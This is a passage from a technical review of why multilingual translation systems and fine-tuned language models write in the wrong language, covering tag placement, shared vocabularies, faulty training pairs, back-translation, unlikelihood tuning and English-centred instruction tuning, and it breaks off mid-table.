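Differences of a few BLEU points in zero-shot translation are hard to interpret when they come from single models. When Rios and colleagues trained their baseline three times with different random starting points, the zero-shot average varied by up to 6.3 points, compared with 0.2 for the trained directions. Training does not reward good zero-shot translation, so two models that are equally good on the trained directions can differ widely on the rest.

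Separate vocabularies in the decoder cut the off-target rate to 5%, but when Chen and colleagues separated them in the encoder as well, the rate jumped to 84%. The link between source and output language also helps to explain this increase. With separate encoder vocabularies, every token in a French sentence belongs only to French, so the model can identify the source language from any word. These tokens always came with English output in training, which made it even easier for the model to learn to produce English whenever the source was French. With a shared encoder vocabulary, names, numbers and words such as "in" also occur in English sources, where the output could be in any of the ten other languages, so they are less reliable signs of English output.

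Chen and colleagues suggest much the same explanation but did not test it separately. The explanation fits the finding by Rios and colleagues that removing all overlap between vocabularies badly hurt zero-shot translation and produced many English tokens. Partial separation seems safe, since language-aware vocabulary sharing on both sides gave a wrong-language rate of 12%.

### Where the tag goes

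Labeling the source language can also make a model translate into the wrong language. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Language Tags Matter for Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation*, compared four tag placements across three datasets. The table shows the off-target rates in percent.

| Placement | IWSLT17 | TED talks | Europarl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target tag before the source sentence | 9.2 | 12.6 | 1.2 |
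| Target tag at the start of the output | 29.5 | 58.5 | 1.1 |
| Source and target tags before the source sentence | 94.1 | 65.0 | 79.5 |
| Source tag before the source sentence, target tag at the start of the output | 48.9 | 77.0 | 2.3 |

All four arrangements scored within 0.3 BLEU of one another on the trained directions of each dataset, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the difference. Adding a source tag next to the target tag raised the rate on IWSLT17 from 9% to 94%. Wu and colleagues found that the decoder then attended almost equally to both tags and may have confused them. The source tag also makes it easier to predict the output language from the source language, as separate encoder vocabularies do. Europarl has about ten times as much data per direction as the other two datasets, which may be why most of the arrangements worked on it.

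The position of the target tag also affects which wrong language appears. *LCS* reports tests of two positions on OPUS-100. With the target tag before the source sentence, 39% of translations were in the source language and 4% were in English. With a source tag before the source sentence and the target tag at the start of the output, fewer than 1% were in the source language and 72% were in English. In the second arrangement, the target tag's influence faded as the output grew longer, and the share of text in the right language fell by about 20 percentage points from the start to the end of a translation.

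*LCS* reports that the encoder's lower layers make sentences from different languages more alike, and its top layer makes them differ again. A target-language tag added at the bottom may therefore get mixed with features of the source language. The *LCS* method gives the lower layers only a source tag and adds a vector for the target language to every token in the top two of six layers. This raised the share of translations in the right language from 44% to 85% without extra parameters. *Registering Source Tokens to Target Language Spaces in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2025) also spreads the target signal over the whole sentence, by pairing each source token with an artificial token that points to the target language and takes on the source token's meaning.

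### Training pairs that are already wrong

Some models copy the source because their training data contain copies. Wang, Jiao and colleagues ran a language detector over the part of OPUS-100 that pairs English with five other languages. In 5.8% of the pairs, the target sentence was in the wrong language, usually the source language. The share was about 9% for French, German and Romanian, but about 1% for Chinese and Japanese. In a second dataset, drawn from translation competitions, the share was 1.5%.

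Removing the faulty pairs cut the off-target rate from 32% to 10% in the model with the target tag before the source sentence, and scores on trained directions stayed about the same. In the tests *LCS* reports, cleaning the data reduced source-language output from 39% to 2.5% for that tag placement. But with the target tag at the start of the output and a source tag before the source sentence, 58% of translations were still in English after cleaning. Faulty pairs therefore account for much of the copying but not for most of the English. They may also explain why copies were a minority of the errors for Chen and colleagues, who also put the target tag before the source sentence but trained on data from the translation competitions.

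A model can also learn to copy from correct translation pairs. Related languages share names and word fragments, so the same token often appears on both sides, and the model may learn to repeat it. Rios and colleagues split words into tokens separately for each language, but still let languages share identical tokens. This reduced the overlap between source and target only slightly in training, from 9.7% to 8.0% of tokens, but reduced it from 25% to 7% in zero-shot translations.

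### Errors that feed on themselves

During training, the decoder predicts each token from the correct tokens before it, but in use it has to continue from its own output, which may already contain a mistake. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. It would explain why Ha and colleagues noticed that early mistakes tend to spread.

Zan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Unlikelihood Tuning on Negative Samples Amazingly Improves Zero-Shot Translation*, tested this by choosing the words the decoder was given as its output so far. They gave a model Dutch sources with tags for various target languages. When the preceding words were in the tagged language, the decoder's internal vectors formed a separate group for each target language, even in translation directions the model had not been trained on. The groups merged when the preceding words were in English. With English sources, the groups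 stayed separate even when the preceding words were in the wrong language. Tags therefore seem to work in zero-shot directions until wrong-language words appear in the output.

This can't explain the first wrong word, because the decoder hasn't written anything yet. Wang, Jiao and colleagues also found that their French-to-German model gave about 39% of its total next-token probability to tokens outside the German vocabulary, even when the preceding words came from a correct German translation.

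Zan and colleagues tried to correct the error with a short extra round of training. They took an ordinary training pair, such as a Chinese sentence with its English translation, and replaced the English tag with one for a third language, such as German. They then trained the model to make the English sentence less likely under the German tag. The loss for each token is:

−log (1 − P(token))

This penalty grows as the model gives more probability to the unwanted token. Ordinary training on correct pairs continued alongside it. On English, French, German, Romanian and Chinese, the off-target rate fell from 62.2% to 2.2%, while the average score on trained directions changed by only 0.1 BLEU. The extra round took 500 updates and 0.8 GPU-hours, about 0.3% of the original training time. Such a short round could hardly have taught the model to write German or Romanian, so it must already have had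 the ability. However, the starting model used a source tag before the source sentence and a target tag at the start of the output. This arrangement often performs badly, so a model with better tagging would have improved less.

Translation systems often use beam search, which extends several partial translations at once and chooses one with a high total probability. A wider search normally does little harm, but Wang, Jiao and colleagues found that it produced more wrong-language output in zero-shot directions. Their model gave wrong-language translations a higher probability than correct ones, so a wider search found them more often.

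One remedy is to block every token that never occurs in training text in the target language. In one study, this cut the off-target rate from 32% to 13%, and combining it with cleaned data brought the rate to 5%. Blocking works badly when languages share many tokens. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, German used 35,000 of the 64,000 tokens, and blocking the rest lowered the French-to-German off-target rate only from 38% to 36%. *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) takes the language of candidate translations into account during the search. On OPUS-100, this reduced the off-target rate from 66% to 25%, but quality rose by only 0.9 BLEU.

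### Filling in the missing directions

Back-translation creates training pairs for the translation directions missing from the data. Zhang and colleagues took each training pair, had the model translate the target sentence into another language chosen at random, and then trained it on the reverse direction. From an English–German pair, for example, the model might translate the German sentence into French and then learn to turn that French back into the original German. Even if the French is poor, the model is trained to produce genuine German from a source other than English.

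OPUS-100 has 9,702 zero-shot directions, too many to translate the whole training set for each, so the team created the new pairs by back-translation during training. The share of translations in the right language rose from 36% to 86%, and zero-shot quality rose from 4.0 to 10.1 BLEU. The trained directions lost about half a BLEU point. Without back-translation, even a model four times as deep, with extra components for each language, reached only 48% in the right language, so a lack of capacity was not the main problem. Translating through English with separate models for each pair produced the right language 85% of the time, according to the same detector. Some of the 14% of errors that remained after back-translation may therefore be detection errors or a result of faulty training data.

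Chen and colleagues created 9 million pairs in advance and trained for as long again. The off-target rate fell from 29% to 1%, and zero-shot quality rose from 10.2 to 16.4 BLEU. Separate decoder vocabularies had an off-target rate of 5% but reached only 12.4 BLEU, so most of the quality improvement came from practice at the new directions and not simply from using the right language. The method took 24 GPU-days and lowered quality from 24.8 to 23.4 BLEU when translating out of English.

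## Does fine-tuning a language model on translation remove the problem?

Fine-tuning a pretrained language model on translation removes some wrong-language output, but in several directions missing from the fine-tuning data, almost every translation is still in the wrong language. Pretrained models have an advantage over translation systems trained from scratch on English-centred pairs, because their pretraining included text in many languages. Many can write French before fine-tuning, and only have to learn to use it when the instruction specifies French.

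### LLaMA before and after fine-tuning

Zan, Shen and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test in *Building Accurate Translation-Tailored LLMs with Language Aware Instruction Tuning*. They fine-tuned LLaMA, a pretrained model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, on 51,000 sentence pairs between English and either Chinese or German, in both directions. Each pair came with a written instruction such as "Translate the following sentences from German to English." They then tested the model on ten translation directions absent from the fine-tuning data, using test sets from WMT, an annual translation competition.

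The table shows off-target rates in percent. Its last column gives the results after a second stage of training against false instructions. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which French–German direction had the higher rate, so both directions share a row here.

| Direction | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | After second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to English | 82.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Russian to English | 69.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
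| Ukrainian to English | 59.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Japanese to English | 39.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| English to Czech | 99.5 | 22.4 | 5.1 |
| English to Russian | 96.7 | 18.3 | 2.7 |
| English to Ukrainian | 97.6 | 83.5 | 15.4 |
| English to Japanese | 98.6 | 96.9 | 88.6 |
| French–German, both directions | 89.0 and 98.1 | 93.8 and 99.5 | 1.2 and 2.2 |
| Average | 83.0 | 41.9 | 12.0 |

Fine-tuning halved the average rate of wrong-language output, but the effect was uneven. The problem almost disappeared in translation into English but got slightly worse in translation between French and German.

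A second experiment used 12,000 pairs from IWSLT, a collection of translated talks, that linked English with German, Chinese and Korean. The training data included every test language as both source and target, so only the combinations, such as Chinese to German, were new. The average off-target rate fell only from 99.8% to 92.5%. German to Korean had the lowest rate, at 63.7%. A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA with the same fine-tuning had a lower overall rate, but it was still 70.1%.

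The pretrained LLaMA's 83% wrong-language rate is a poor measure of a preference for English. When asked for English, the model wrote in another language in 39–83% of cases, which a preference for English can't explain. It may have repeated or continued the source sentence instead of translating it. Part of the drop from 83.0% to 41.9% after fine-tuning therefore probably comes from learning to translate at all.

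*Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) provides some evidence that starting to translate is a separate step. It identifies an internal feature of Google's Gemma 2 that affects how often the model fails to translate. The paper counts output as a failure if it is empty, in the wrong language or too unclear for the detector. Amplifying the feature lowered the failure rate by up to 13.7 percentage points, and removing it raised the rate by up to 17.3 points. The same amplification had little effect on summarising or on finding names in a text.

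### Which explanation fits?

The fine-tuning data allowed the same shortcut as the data for models trained from scratch. Every German or Chinese source sentence had an English translation, so a model could learn the rule "if the source isn't English, write English." That rule predicts the near-perfect results into English and the failure between French and German, but so does a tendency to write English left over from pretraining.

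Zan and colleagues don't report which language the wrong outputs were in, which would be the deciding fact. If the model was given French and asked for German, French output would mean it was copying, while English output would rule out copying but leave either account possible. The wrong-language rates before fine-tuning don't help much either, because they were already so high between French and German that they could hardly have risen further even if fine-tuning did harm.

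The results show that the model gave the instruction too little weight. Fine-tuning LLaMA on the same sentence pairs, but with the instruction after the source sentence instead of before it, lowered the rate of wrong-language output on IWSLT from 92.5% to 46.1%. Mixing in Alpaca, a set of general instructions with answers, gave a similar rate, 47.1%. For English-to-Ukrainian translation, writing the prompt in the target language lowered the rate from 83.5% to 12.9% without further training, so the fine-tuned model could already write Ukrainian. The same change, however, raised the rates for Czech and Russian.

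A better test of over-generalised fine-tuning varies the language of the training answers. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 2 7B, each on 1,024 examples of a single translation direction. They tested every copy on 11 directions into and out of English and compared it with a model trained on the same amount of data from ten directions.

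Copies trained only on German to English or Chinese to English kept at least 98.6% of the comparison model's COMET score when translating into English, but their scores dropped sharply when they translated out of English. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such a model may "misinterpret the task as only generating in English". Copies trained on English to German, or between French and German, lost little when translating from English into other languages, including ones absent from their training.

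This asymmetry is a problem for the simplest version of over-generalisation. If a model merely learned to write the one language it saw in the answers, training on English to German should have produced German everywhere. A combination of the two explanations is more plausible. Pretraining on mostly English text makes "always write English" an easy rule to learn, and English-only answers are consistent with that rule.

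COMET can give high scores to text in the wrong language, so the small losses may hide some wrong-language output. Zhu and colleagues found that the failed translations often just repeated the source. Those sources were in English, so copying would look the same as a preference for English. Translating from German to French would distinguish the two, but every tested direction included English.

In another of their experiments, they replaced the German answers in the English-to-German training data with crude word-by-word translations. The model then translated word by word in other directions too. For example, it turned a German sentence meaning "I find that really annoying" into "The find I honestly said very annoying." The same kind of noise did less damage in Hausa, a language that Llama 2 handles poorly. They suggest that the model couldn't detect the flaws in Hausa well enough to reproduce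 them.

Small amounts of varied data can prevent the English-only misreading. Fine-tuned on 32 examples spread over ten translation directions, Llama 2 matched or beat three general chat models of similar size at translation. With 1,024 examples, training on English and German in both directions worked about as well as training on all ten. But the LLaMA experiments also included both directions and still failed between French and German, so two-way training may only work for translation to or from English.

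### Training against a false instruction

The second stage in the LLaMA experiments tries to make the instruction matter. It adapts the method that Zan and colleagues had used in 2023 on models trained from scratch, replacing the false language tag with a false written instruction. The training data contain a source sentence *x*, its correct translation *y* and the true instruction *i*. For each such example, the team draws a different instruction *i′* from elsewhere in the data and minimises:

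L = −log P(y | i, x) − α log(1 − P(y | i′, x))

The first term rewards the correct translation under the true instruction, and the second, the unlikelihood loss, penalises the same translation under the false instruction. The weight α was 0.05 in the main experiments.

In one of the paper's examples, *x* is a German sentence about a man who says he has built a WiFi doorbell, and *y* is its English translation. The true instruction is to translate from German to English, and the false one is to translate from English to Chinese. Suppose the model ignores the instruction and gives the English sentence a probability of 0.9 under both. (Real sentence probabilities are much lower.) With natural logarithms, the first term is 0.105 and the penalty is 2.303, which the weight reduces to 0.115, for a total of 0.220.

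If training lowers the probability of the English sentence under the false instruction to 0.1, the weighted penalty becomes 0.005 and the total loss falls to about 0.111. Making the sentence less likely under both instructions would increase the first term. The loss is therefore lower for a model whose answer depends on the instruction, and the shortcut "German in, English out" no longer fits the training data.

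The average off-target rate fell from 41.9% to 12.0% on WMT and from 92.5% to 0.3% on IWSLT. Between French and German, BLEU rose from 4.4 to 30.1 in one direction and from 3.3 to 23.3 in the other. The second stage took 100 updates on batches of eight, and on IWSLT wrong-language output had almost disappeared after about 60 updates.

Neither stage included any French, so LLaMA must have learned to write it in pretraining. The false instructions didn't mention French either, which suggests that the model learned more generally to write in the language an instruction names.

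Translation from English to Japanese hardly improved, with a final wrong-language rate of 88.6%. Without that direction, the WMT average would be 3.5%. The team suggests that LLaMA's vocabulary handles non-Western languages poorly, but the IWSLT rates for translation into Chinese and Korean were all below 1%. The IWSLT fine-tuning data included both of those languages, whereas the WMT data had no Japanese. Learning to follow instructions may not be enough when neither pretraining nor fine-tuning has taught the model to write the language well.

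Choosing the right language also doesn't guarantee a good translation. The IWSLT average rose from 0.9 to only 6.1 BLEU. The side effects were small. The average for trained directions fell from 20.0 to 19.7 BLEU, and in the version that included Alpaca data, the share of general answers that GPT-4 rated above a reference model's fell from 45.4% to 43.3%. The side effects were larger when α exceeded 0.3, with translation quality falling from 42.2 to 38.8 on BLEURT, a learned metric that compares translations with human ones.

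### Copying as an inherited habit

Copying source text is a clearer case of a pretraining tendency that survives fine-tuning. Some translation models are first pretrained on denoising, in which the model restores damaged text. About 65% of the tokens in that task are copies, compared with less than 10% in translation. An English word copied into a German translation is often a small instance of wrong-language output.

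In *On the Copying Behaviors of Pre-Training for Neural Machine Translation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) compared two models trained on 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs, one starting from random weights and the other from mBART, a multilingual model pretrained to reconstruct corrupted text. They measured the share of output words that also appeared in the source, ignoring punctuation.

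After 100 training steps, the mBART model copied 89.4% of its words, while the model trained from scratch copied none. By the end, the mBART model copied 10.8% and the other model 9.3%, compared with 8.5% in human translations. Of the words the mBART model copied, 27.6% were absent from the human translation, compared with 17.4% for the model trained from scratch. Much of the excess was in names and titles, such as "Marshal" left in English within a German sentence.

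Copying thus fits the predictions for a surviving prior. The tendency came from pretraining, and fine-tuning on millions of examples reduced it but didn't eliminate it. The two models also differed in batch size and other training settings, so the comparison isn't perfect. Little copying remained, and pretraining improved translation overall, from 28.3 to 29.4 BLEU.

Liu and colleagues reduced the copying without retraining. At each step, they multiplied the probability of any token found in the source by 0.7, except for punctuation and the end marker. The copying share dropped to 9.2% and BLEU rose to 29.6. This penalty doesn't change the weights, so the underlying tendency remains. Penalizing copying also isn't always desirable. A multiplier of 1.2, which encourages copying, worked better for a German-to-English model trained on medical texts and tested on computing texts, where many terms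 should stay unchanged.

### Translation models in 2025 and 2026

Failure rates in recent translation-tuned models vary widely by target language. *Evaluating the Impact of Verbal Multiword Expressions on Machine Translation* (2025) tested several systems on English sentences, many with idioms and phrasal verbs, and used a language detector to find invalid outputs. LLaMAX3, a Llama 3 model tuned for more than 100 languages, failed on 99.9% of sentences into Turkish and 99.8% into Japanese, but 16.0% into German. GemmaX2, a translation model derived from Gemma 2, failed on 75.7% into Czech, 53.2% into Spanish and 11.4% into Russian.

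Some of these failures are English sentences left untranslated, so they don't all come from choosing the wrong language. But in one case GemmaX2 answered a request for Turkish with an accurate French translation, which is neither copying nor a return to English. GemmaX2 also had the best quality scores in the comparison once the invalid outputs were removed, so the very high failure rates may partly reflect prompts that didn't suit the model.

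In *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) show how much the prompt can matter. They tested 22 language pairs with 3,000 sentences each, using three prompts. The simplest only labelled the source text and named the target language. The second asked for a translation, and the third added that the model should output only the target text. The table gives the percentage of outputs in the wrong language. Tower-Plus is tuned for translation, and the other models are general-purpose.

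| Model | Labels only | Request to translate | Only the target text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower-Plus 72B | 2.05 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 1.18 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 4.93 | 12.47 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 15.22 | 8.08 | 4.10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31.82 | 31.82 | 0.46 |

With the clearest prompt, Tower-Plus had no advantage over the best general models. Its lead with vaguer prompts is partly due to other models adding commentary, because English commentary can make a detector label a correct translation as English. Gemma 3 added explanations to at least 97% of its answers under the first two prompts.

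Even after fine-tuning on translation, a model can write in the wrong language when it translates to or from languages it covers poorly. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) reports that TowerInstruct, an earlier model in the Tower family, tended to write in other languages when translating from Czech to Ukrainian, even when the prompt had no errors. Heavy spelling errors in the prompt made wrong-language output more common for every model and language pair in the study.

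Tower-Plus translates very poorly from English to Tamil, but probably not mainly because it writes in the wrong language. It scored 0.5 BLEU, compared with 12.5 for Google Translate. Its overall wrong-language rate of 0.58% amounts to about 380 sentences. Even if all of them were from English to Tamil, they would make up only 13% of the 3,000 translations in that direction. Most of the rest were apparently in Tamil, or too unclear for the detector to assign confidently to another language.

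## When does fine-tuning itself cause the wrong language?

Several widely used chat models began to answer in the wrong language only after fine-tuning. The LLaMA translation experiments could hardly have shown this, because the pretrained model already failed 83% of the time. Marchisio and colleagues were better placed to detect it. They gave the monolingual prompts of the Language Confusion Benchmark to four base models (pretrained but not yet tuned to follow instructions) and to their chat versions. The table shows line-level pass rates in percent, first for Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese, then for all 15 languages.

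| Model | Six languages, base | Six languages, tuned | All languages, base | All languages, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 98.5 | 6.0 | 97.5 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.7 | 12.1 | 94.8 | 46.0 |
| Command R | 85.9 | 99.6 | 86.3 | 98.6 |
| Command R+ | 78.4 | 99.2 | 82.1 | 99.2 |

If the Llama chat models had simply kept a pretraining tendency to write English, the base models should have shown it too. They rarely did, so something in the tuning must have brought it out. Tuning had the opposite effect on the Command models, so instruction tuning doesn't always cause this problem.

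The six languages show the worst of the damage. Llama 2 fell from 100% to 0% in Korean, but only from 98.0% to 95.7% in Spanish. Llama 3 improved slightly in Spanish but fell from 96.9% to 31.0% in German, so the problem wasn't limited to distant languages or other scripts.

The base models had an easier task. A base model continues text, and the most likely continuation of a Korean question is more Korean, such as a second question. GPT-3 similarly responded to the French story prompt with more French prompts. The pass rate counts such continuations as passes, so the 98.5% shows that Llama 2 could stay in a language, but not which language the base model would have used for a helpful answer.

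### One base model, different tuning data

Comparing released models can't show which part of the tuning caused the problem, so Marchisio and colleagues also tuned Command R Base themselves. One version received only English examples, first in supervised fine-tuning and then in preference tuning. For the other, they added multilingual data, which made up 10% of the supervised examples and half of the preference data. Most of it was machine-translated from English datasets. The table gives pass rates in percent.

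| Training | Monolingual, lines | Monolingual, words | Cross-lingual, lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Command R Base) | 86.2 | 98.7 | 1.1 |
| English supervised tuning | 77.8 | 96.2 | 78.3 |
| English preference tuning added | 74.3 | 90.9 | 85.7 |
| Multilingual supervised tuning | 98.3 | 95.5 | 78.2 |
| Multilingual preference tuning added | 98.9 | 93.4 | 89.4 |

English-only tuning made monolingual answers worse at both stages, while a supervised mixture that was still 90% English nearly removed the problem. Marchisio and colleagues conclude that English-centred tuning probably explains the Llama results as well. The direction is the same, but the effect was much smaller in Command R Base, which lost about 12 points over the two stages, compared with about 49 for each Llama model. Meta's tuning may have been heavier or different in some other way.

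The average also combines two opposite effects. English supervised tuning lowered the pass rate by more than 20 points each in Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Turkish. Arabic fell furthest, from 94.9% to 54.1%. But Italian rose from 74.0% to 96.0%, Indonesian from 72.2% to 89.0%, and Chinese from 68.1% to 82.0%. A likely reason is that the base model often translated prompts instead of answering them, which put its output in the wrong language. Instruction tuning teaches a model to answer, even when the training data is in English, so English tuning would remove these errors while adding English answers elsewhere.

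The cross-lingual results fit the surviving-prior explanation much better. When asked in English to reply in another language, the base model almost never did, presumably because English text usually continues in English. Tuning raised the pass rate from 1.1% to about 78%, and at the supervised stage English-only examples worked as well as multilingual ones. Marchisio and colleagues suggest that the model needed practice at following English instructions here. It could already write in the other languages, since the base model passed 95.0% of these prompts when given five worked examples.

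The same English-only training thus made the model far better at following "Reply in Korean" and worse at answering a Korean question in Korean. A general shift of probability towards English would have hurt both, but the harm was confined to cases where the user only implied the language.

Preference tuning also introduced stray English words, even with multilingual data. Marchisio and colleagues suggest a possible cause that doesn't depend on the language of the examples, though they did not test it. Direct preference optimisation can lower the probability of the preferred answers as well as the rejected ones, which leaves more probability for tokens that were in neither.

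### Accidental translation

Xue and colleagues saw fine-tuning cause wrong-language output before chat models became common, when mT5 produced accidental translations. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation*, Vu, Barua and colleagues (2022) studied the error in a task with longer outputs. They fine-tuned mT5 on summaries of English how-to articles, then gave it articles in 17 other languages and expected each summary to be in the language of its article.

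The smallest model, with 300 million parameters, wrote Russian summaries 0.0% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the largest, with 13 billion. By the first saved checkpoint, after 5,000 training steps, more than 60% of the characters that even the largest model wrote for Russian and Thai articles were already basic Latin letters, digits or punctuation. It recovered only modestly over the next 95,000 steps.

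Vu and colleagues also tried prompt tuning, which freezes all the model's weights and trains only a short sequence of artificial tokens placed before the input. With 100 such tokens, the success rate in Russian was 10.1% for the smallest model and 84.4% for the largest. The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning isn't quite fair, because the prompt-tuned models had first received extra training in continuing text in all the languages. The longer the team trained the tokens on English summaries, the more unwanted English appeared.

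The team calls this catastrophic forgetting, but prompt tuning can't literally make a model forget. It leaves the weights unchanged, so the model hadn't lost its ability to write Russian, and deleting the 100 tokens would restore its earlier behaviour exactly. Training found an input that steers the model towards English summaries. Ordinary fine-tuning may do something similar, although it can also damage the weights that produce Russian.

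Li and Murray (2023), in *Why Does Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation Fail?*, propose a mechanism. They argue that fine-tuning in one language makes the encoder's vectors for all languages more alike, until the decoder can no longer tell which language the input was in. To measure this, they average the encoder's vectors over the tokens of a sentence and compare the results for a sentence and its translation, using the cosine of the angle between them:

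similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A toy example shows how fine-tuning can remove most of the information about a sentence's language. Suppose each sentence is represented by two numbers, the first for meaning and the second for language, so that "I am happy" is (3, 1) and "Je suis content" is (3, −1). Their cosine similarity is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. If fine-tuning shrinks the second number to 0.1 and −0.1, the similarity rises to 0.998. The meaning is intact, but the French sentence is now hard to tell apart from the English one.

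Whether this matters depends on the task, and the paper measures the difference as label overlap:

label overlap = sentence pairs that need the same output ÷ all sentence pairs

For judging sentiment, both versions of the happy sentence need the label "positive", so the overlap is 100%. Treating the two languages alike helps the model, because whatever it learns about English sentences also applies to French ones. A title or summary, however, must be in the same language as the input. In a sample of five languages from the how-to summaries, the overlap was 0.13%, mostly numbers and names. A decoder that receives the same vectors for both inputs must produce the same output for both, and after English-only training that output will be English.

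The similarity did rise during fine-tuning on English data for summarising, part-of-speech tagging and paraphrase recognition. Higher similarity correlated with better transfer to other languages in the tagging and paraphrase tasks (rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.91) and with worse transfer in three writing tasks (−0.33 to −0.39). The correlations for the writing tasks are fairly weak, and the rising similarity could be a by-product of heavy fine-tuning rather than the cause of the English output.

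Li and Murray reduced both the similarity and the errors by fine-tuning on two languages instead of one, with the same total number of examples. This doesn't isolate the effect of the similarity either, because once some answers are in a second language, the shortcut "always write English" no longer fits the data.

In a more telling experiment, reported only in an appendix, they fine-tuned mT5 to write titles in German and then gave it French and Spanish texts. The table shows a language detector's average confidence, in percent, that the titles were in German and that they were in the language of the text.

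| Fine-tuned on | French texts: German | French texts: French | Spanish texts: German | Spanish texts: Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 67.7 | 20.5 | 73.6 | 18.8 |
| German and English | 15.2 | 76.2 | 14.9 | 78.4 |
| German and Chinese | 9.8 | 88.2 | 11.2 | 86.4 |

The wrong language was the language of the fine-tuning data, as we would expect if fine-tuning had over-generalised. A surviving preference for English would have produced English titles, but German and French together account for nearly all the titles, so few can have been English. Fine-tuning was clearly the source of the error for this model and task. However, mT5's pretraining was much more multilingual than Llama's, so its preference for English was probably weaker before fine-tuning.

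### Too much tuning and too little

If fine-tuning causes the error, heavier fine-tuning should make it worse. Chirkova and Nikoulina tested this on mT5 and mBART by varying the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Lower rates almost eliminated wrong-language output. Even among the rates at which a model learned the English task well, the higher ones led it to answer in English when the input was in another language. This is hard to explain as an earlier tendency surviving fine-tuning, because heavier fine-tuning should weaken such a tendency.

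English scores were usually slightly better at higher learning rates, so the high-rate models might have been giving better answers in the wrong language. Chirkova, Liang and Nikoulina (2023), in *Empirical study of pretrained multilingual language models for zero-shot cross-lingual knowledge transfer*, checked this by translating the outputs into the required languages. For summaries by mT5, the high-rate model's translated outputs scored 4.0 on ROUGE-2, a measure of the two-word sequences shared with a human summary. The low-rate model scored 7.7 without translation. Translation loses some points, but the gap suggests that the higher rate had also damaged the content.

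In pretraining, mT5 learned to fill gaps in a text, with special markers showing where each missing piece belongs. When the learning rate in fine-tuning was too low, it still sometimes put these markers in its summaries, and occasionally it wrote only a fragment of a sentence after one, as if filling a gap. Raising the rate first caused answers that mixed languages and then answers wholly in English. In this one model, then, too much fine-tuning created a new tendency to answer in the wrong language.

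The result extends to larger models that follow instructions. In *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*, Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024) tuned Llama 2 13B on Dolly, a set of 15,000 English instructions with answers, and tested it in French, Portuguese and Russian. At a well-chosen learning rate, human judges gave it 1.87 out of 2 for using the right language, although both its pretraining and its tuning were mainly in English. A learning rate ten times higher made it mix languages more.

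The amount of data also mattered. A copy tuned on only 1,000 carefully selected English examples scored 1.27 for language, and no learning rate fixed it. Its English answers remained nearly as good as before, so a developer who tested only in English would have missed the problem. The three test languages all have plentiful text online, and results for other languages could be worse.

*Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality* (2024) describes an even clearer exception. The researchers tuned 12 copies of a multilingual model, each on instructions in a single language. They read the outputs themselves and report that all the copies consistently answered in the language of the instruction. They give no error count, but frequent errors would have been easy to notice.

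When every instruction and answer is in English, the examples fit the rules "answer in English" and "answer in the language of the question" equally well, which makes these exceptions less puzzling. The rule the model learns depends on its pretraining and on how strongly fine-tuning changes it. This may be why small changes in the set-up have such large effects.

### Did tuning teach English or select it?

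The drop from 98.5% to 6.0% in Llama 2 shows that tuning changed the behaviour, but not where the English came from. The model may have learned a rule from the tuning data, such as "answers are in English". Or pretraining may have already linked helpful, well-organised answers with English, perhaps because most such text on the web is in English. Tuning would then have led to English answers simply by making the model write like an assistant.

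A made-up example shows that the second account can produce a collapse of the same size. Suppose that a base model, given a Korean question, continues in the style of an ordinary web page 99% of the time and in the style of an assistant 1% of the time. The web-page text is in English in 1% of cases and the assistant's answer in 90%. The overall chance of English is:

0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.90 ≈ 1.9%

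Now suppose that tuning reverses the two styles, so that the model writes like an assistant 99% of the time, and changes nothing else:

0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.90 ≈ 89.1%

The pass rate falls from about 98% to 11% after tuning, although the tuning taught the model nothing about languages. A base model with a high pass rate may therefore still have a tendency towards English that appears only when it answers questions.

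One way to separate the two accounts is to get assistant-like answers from a base model without fine-tuning it. When Marchisio and colleagues put the monolingual prompts into a plain question-and-answer layout, Command R Base scored 85.3%, almost the same as the 86.2% it scored without the layout. If the model had a strong tendency to answer questions in English, the layout should have lowered the score. But the layout may be too weak a cue, and the result may not hold for Llama. A more direct test would be to give the Llama base models a few English questions with English answers, followed by a Korean question.

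When Chirkova and Nikoulina added an instruction to answer in a third language, such as French or German, their English-tuned Llama 2 complied in 47% of cases if the prompt was in English and 79% if it was in Russian. The model seems to have learned to answer English prompts in English, which is consistent with its tuning data. If it had learned to answer in English whatever the prompt's language, it should have had at least as much trouble with the Russian prompts. But the cross-lingual failure of Command R Base shows that a base model can also behave this way, so some of the difference may come from pretraining. The samples were also small.

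### Short answers in seven languages

The two accounts also make different predictions about base models' answers to factual questions. Rahmati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *CoCo-CoLa*, used a set of trivia questions that exists in several languages with the same content. They fine-tuned separate copies of four models, each on one of seven languages, and asked whether a correct answer came in the language of the question or in English:

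ratio = correct answers in the question's language ÷ (correct answers in the question's language + correct answers in English)

They counted only questions whose answers differ between the two languages, since a name such as "Paris" would fit both. If a model answers 40 French questions correctly in French and another 10 correctly in English, its ratio is 80%. The table shows averages over French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, in percent. An answer counts toward accuracy if it is correct in either language.

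| Model | Ratio, base | Ratio, tuned on English | Ratio, tuned on the question's language | Accuracy, tuned on English | Accuracy, tuned on the question's language |
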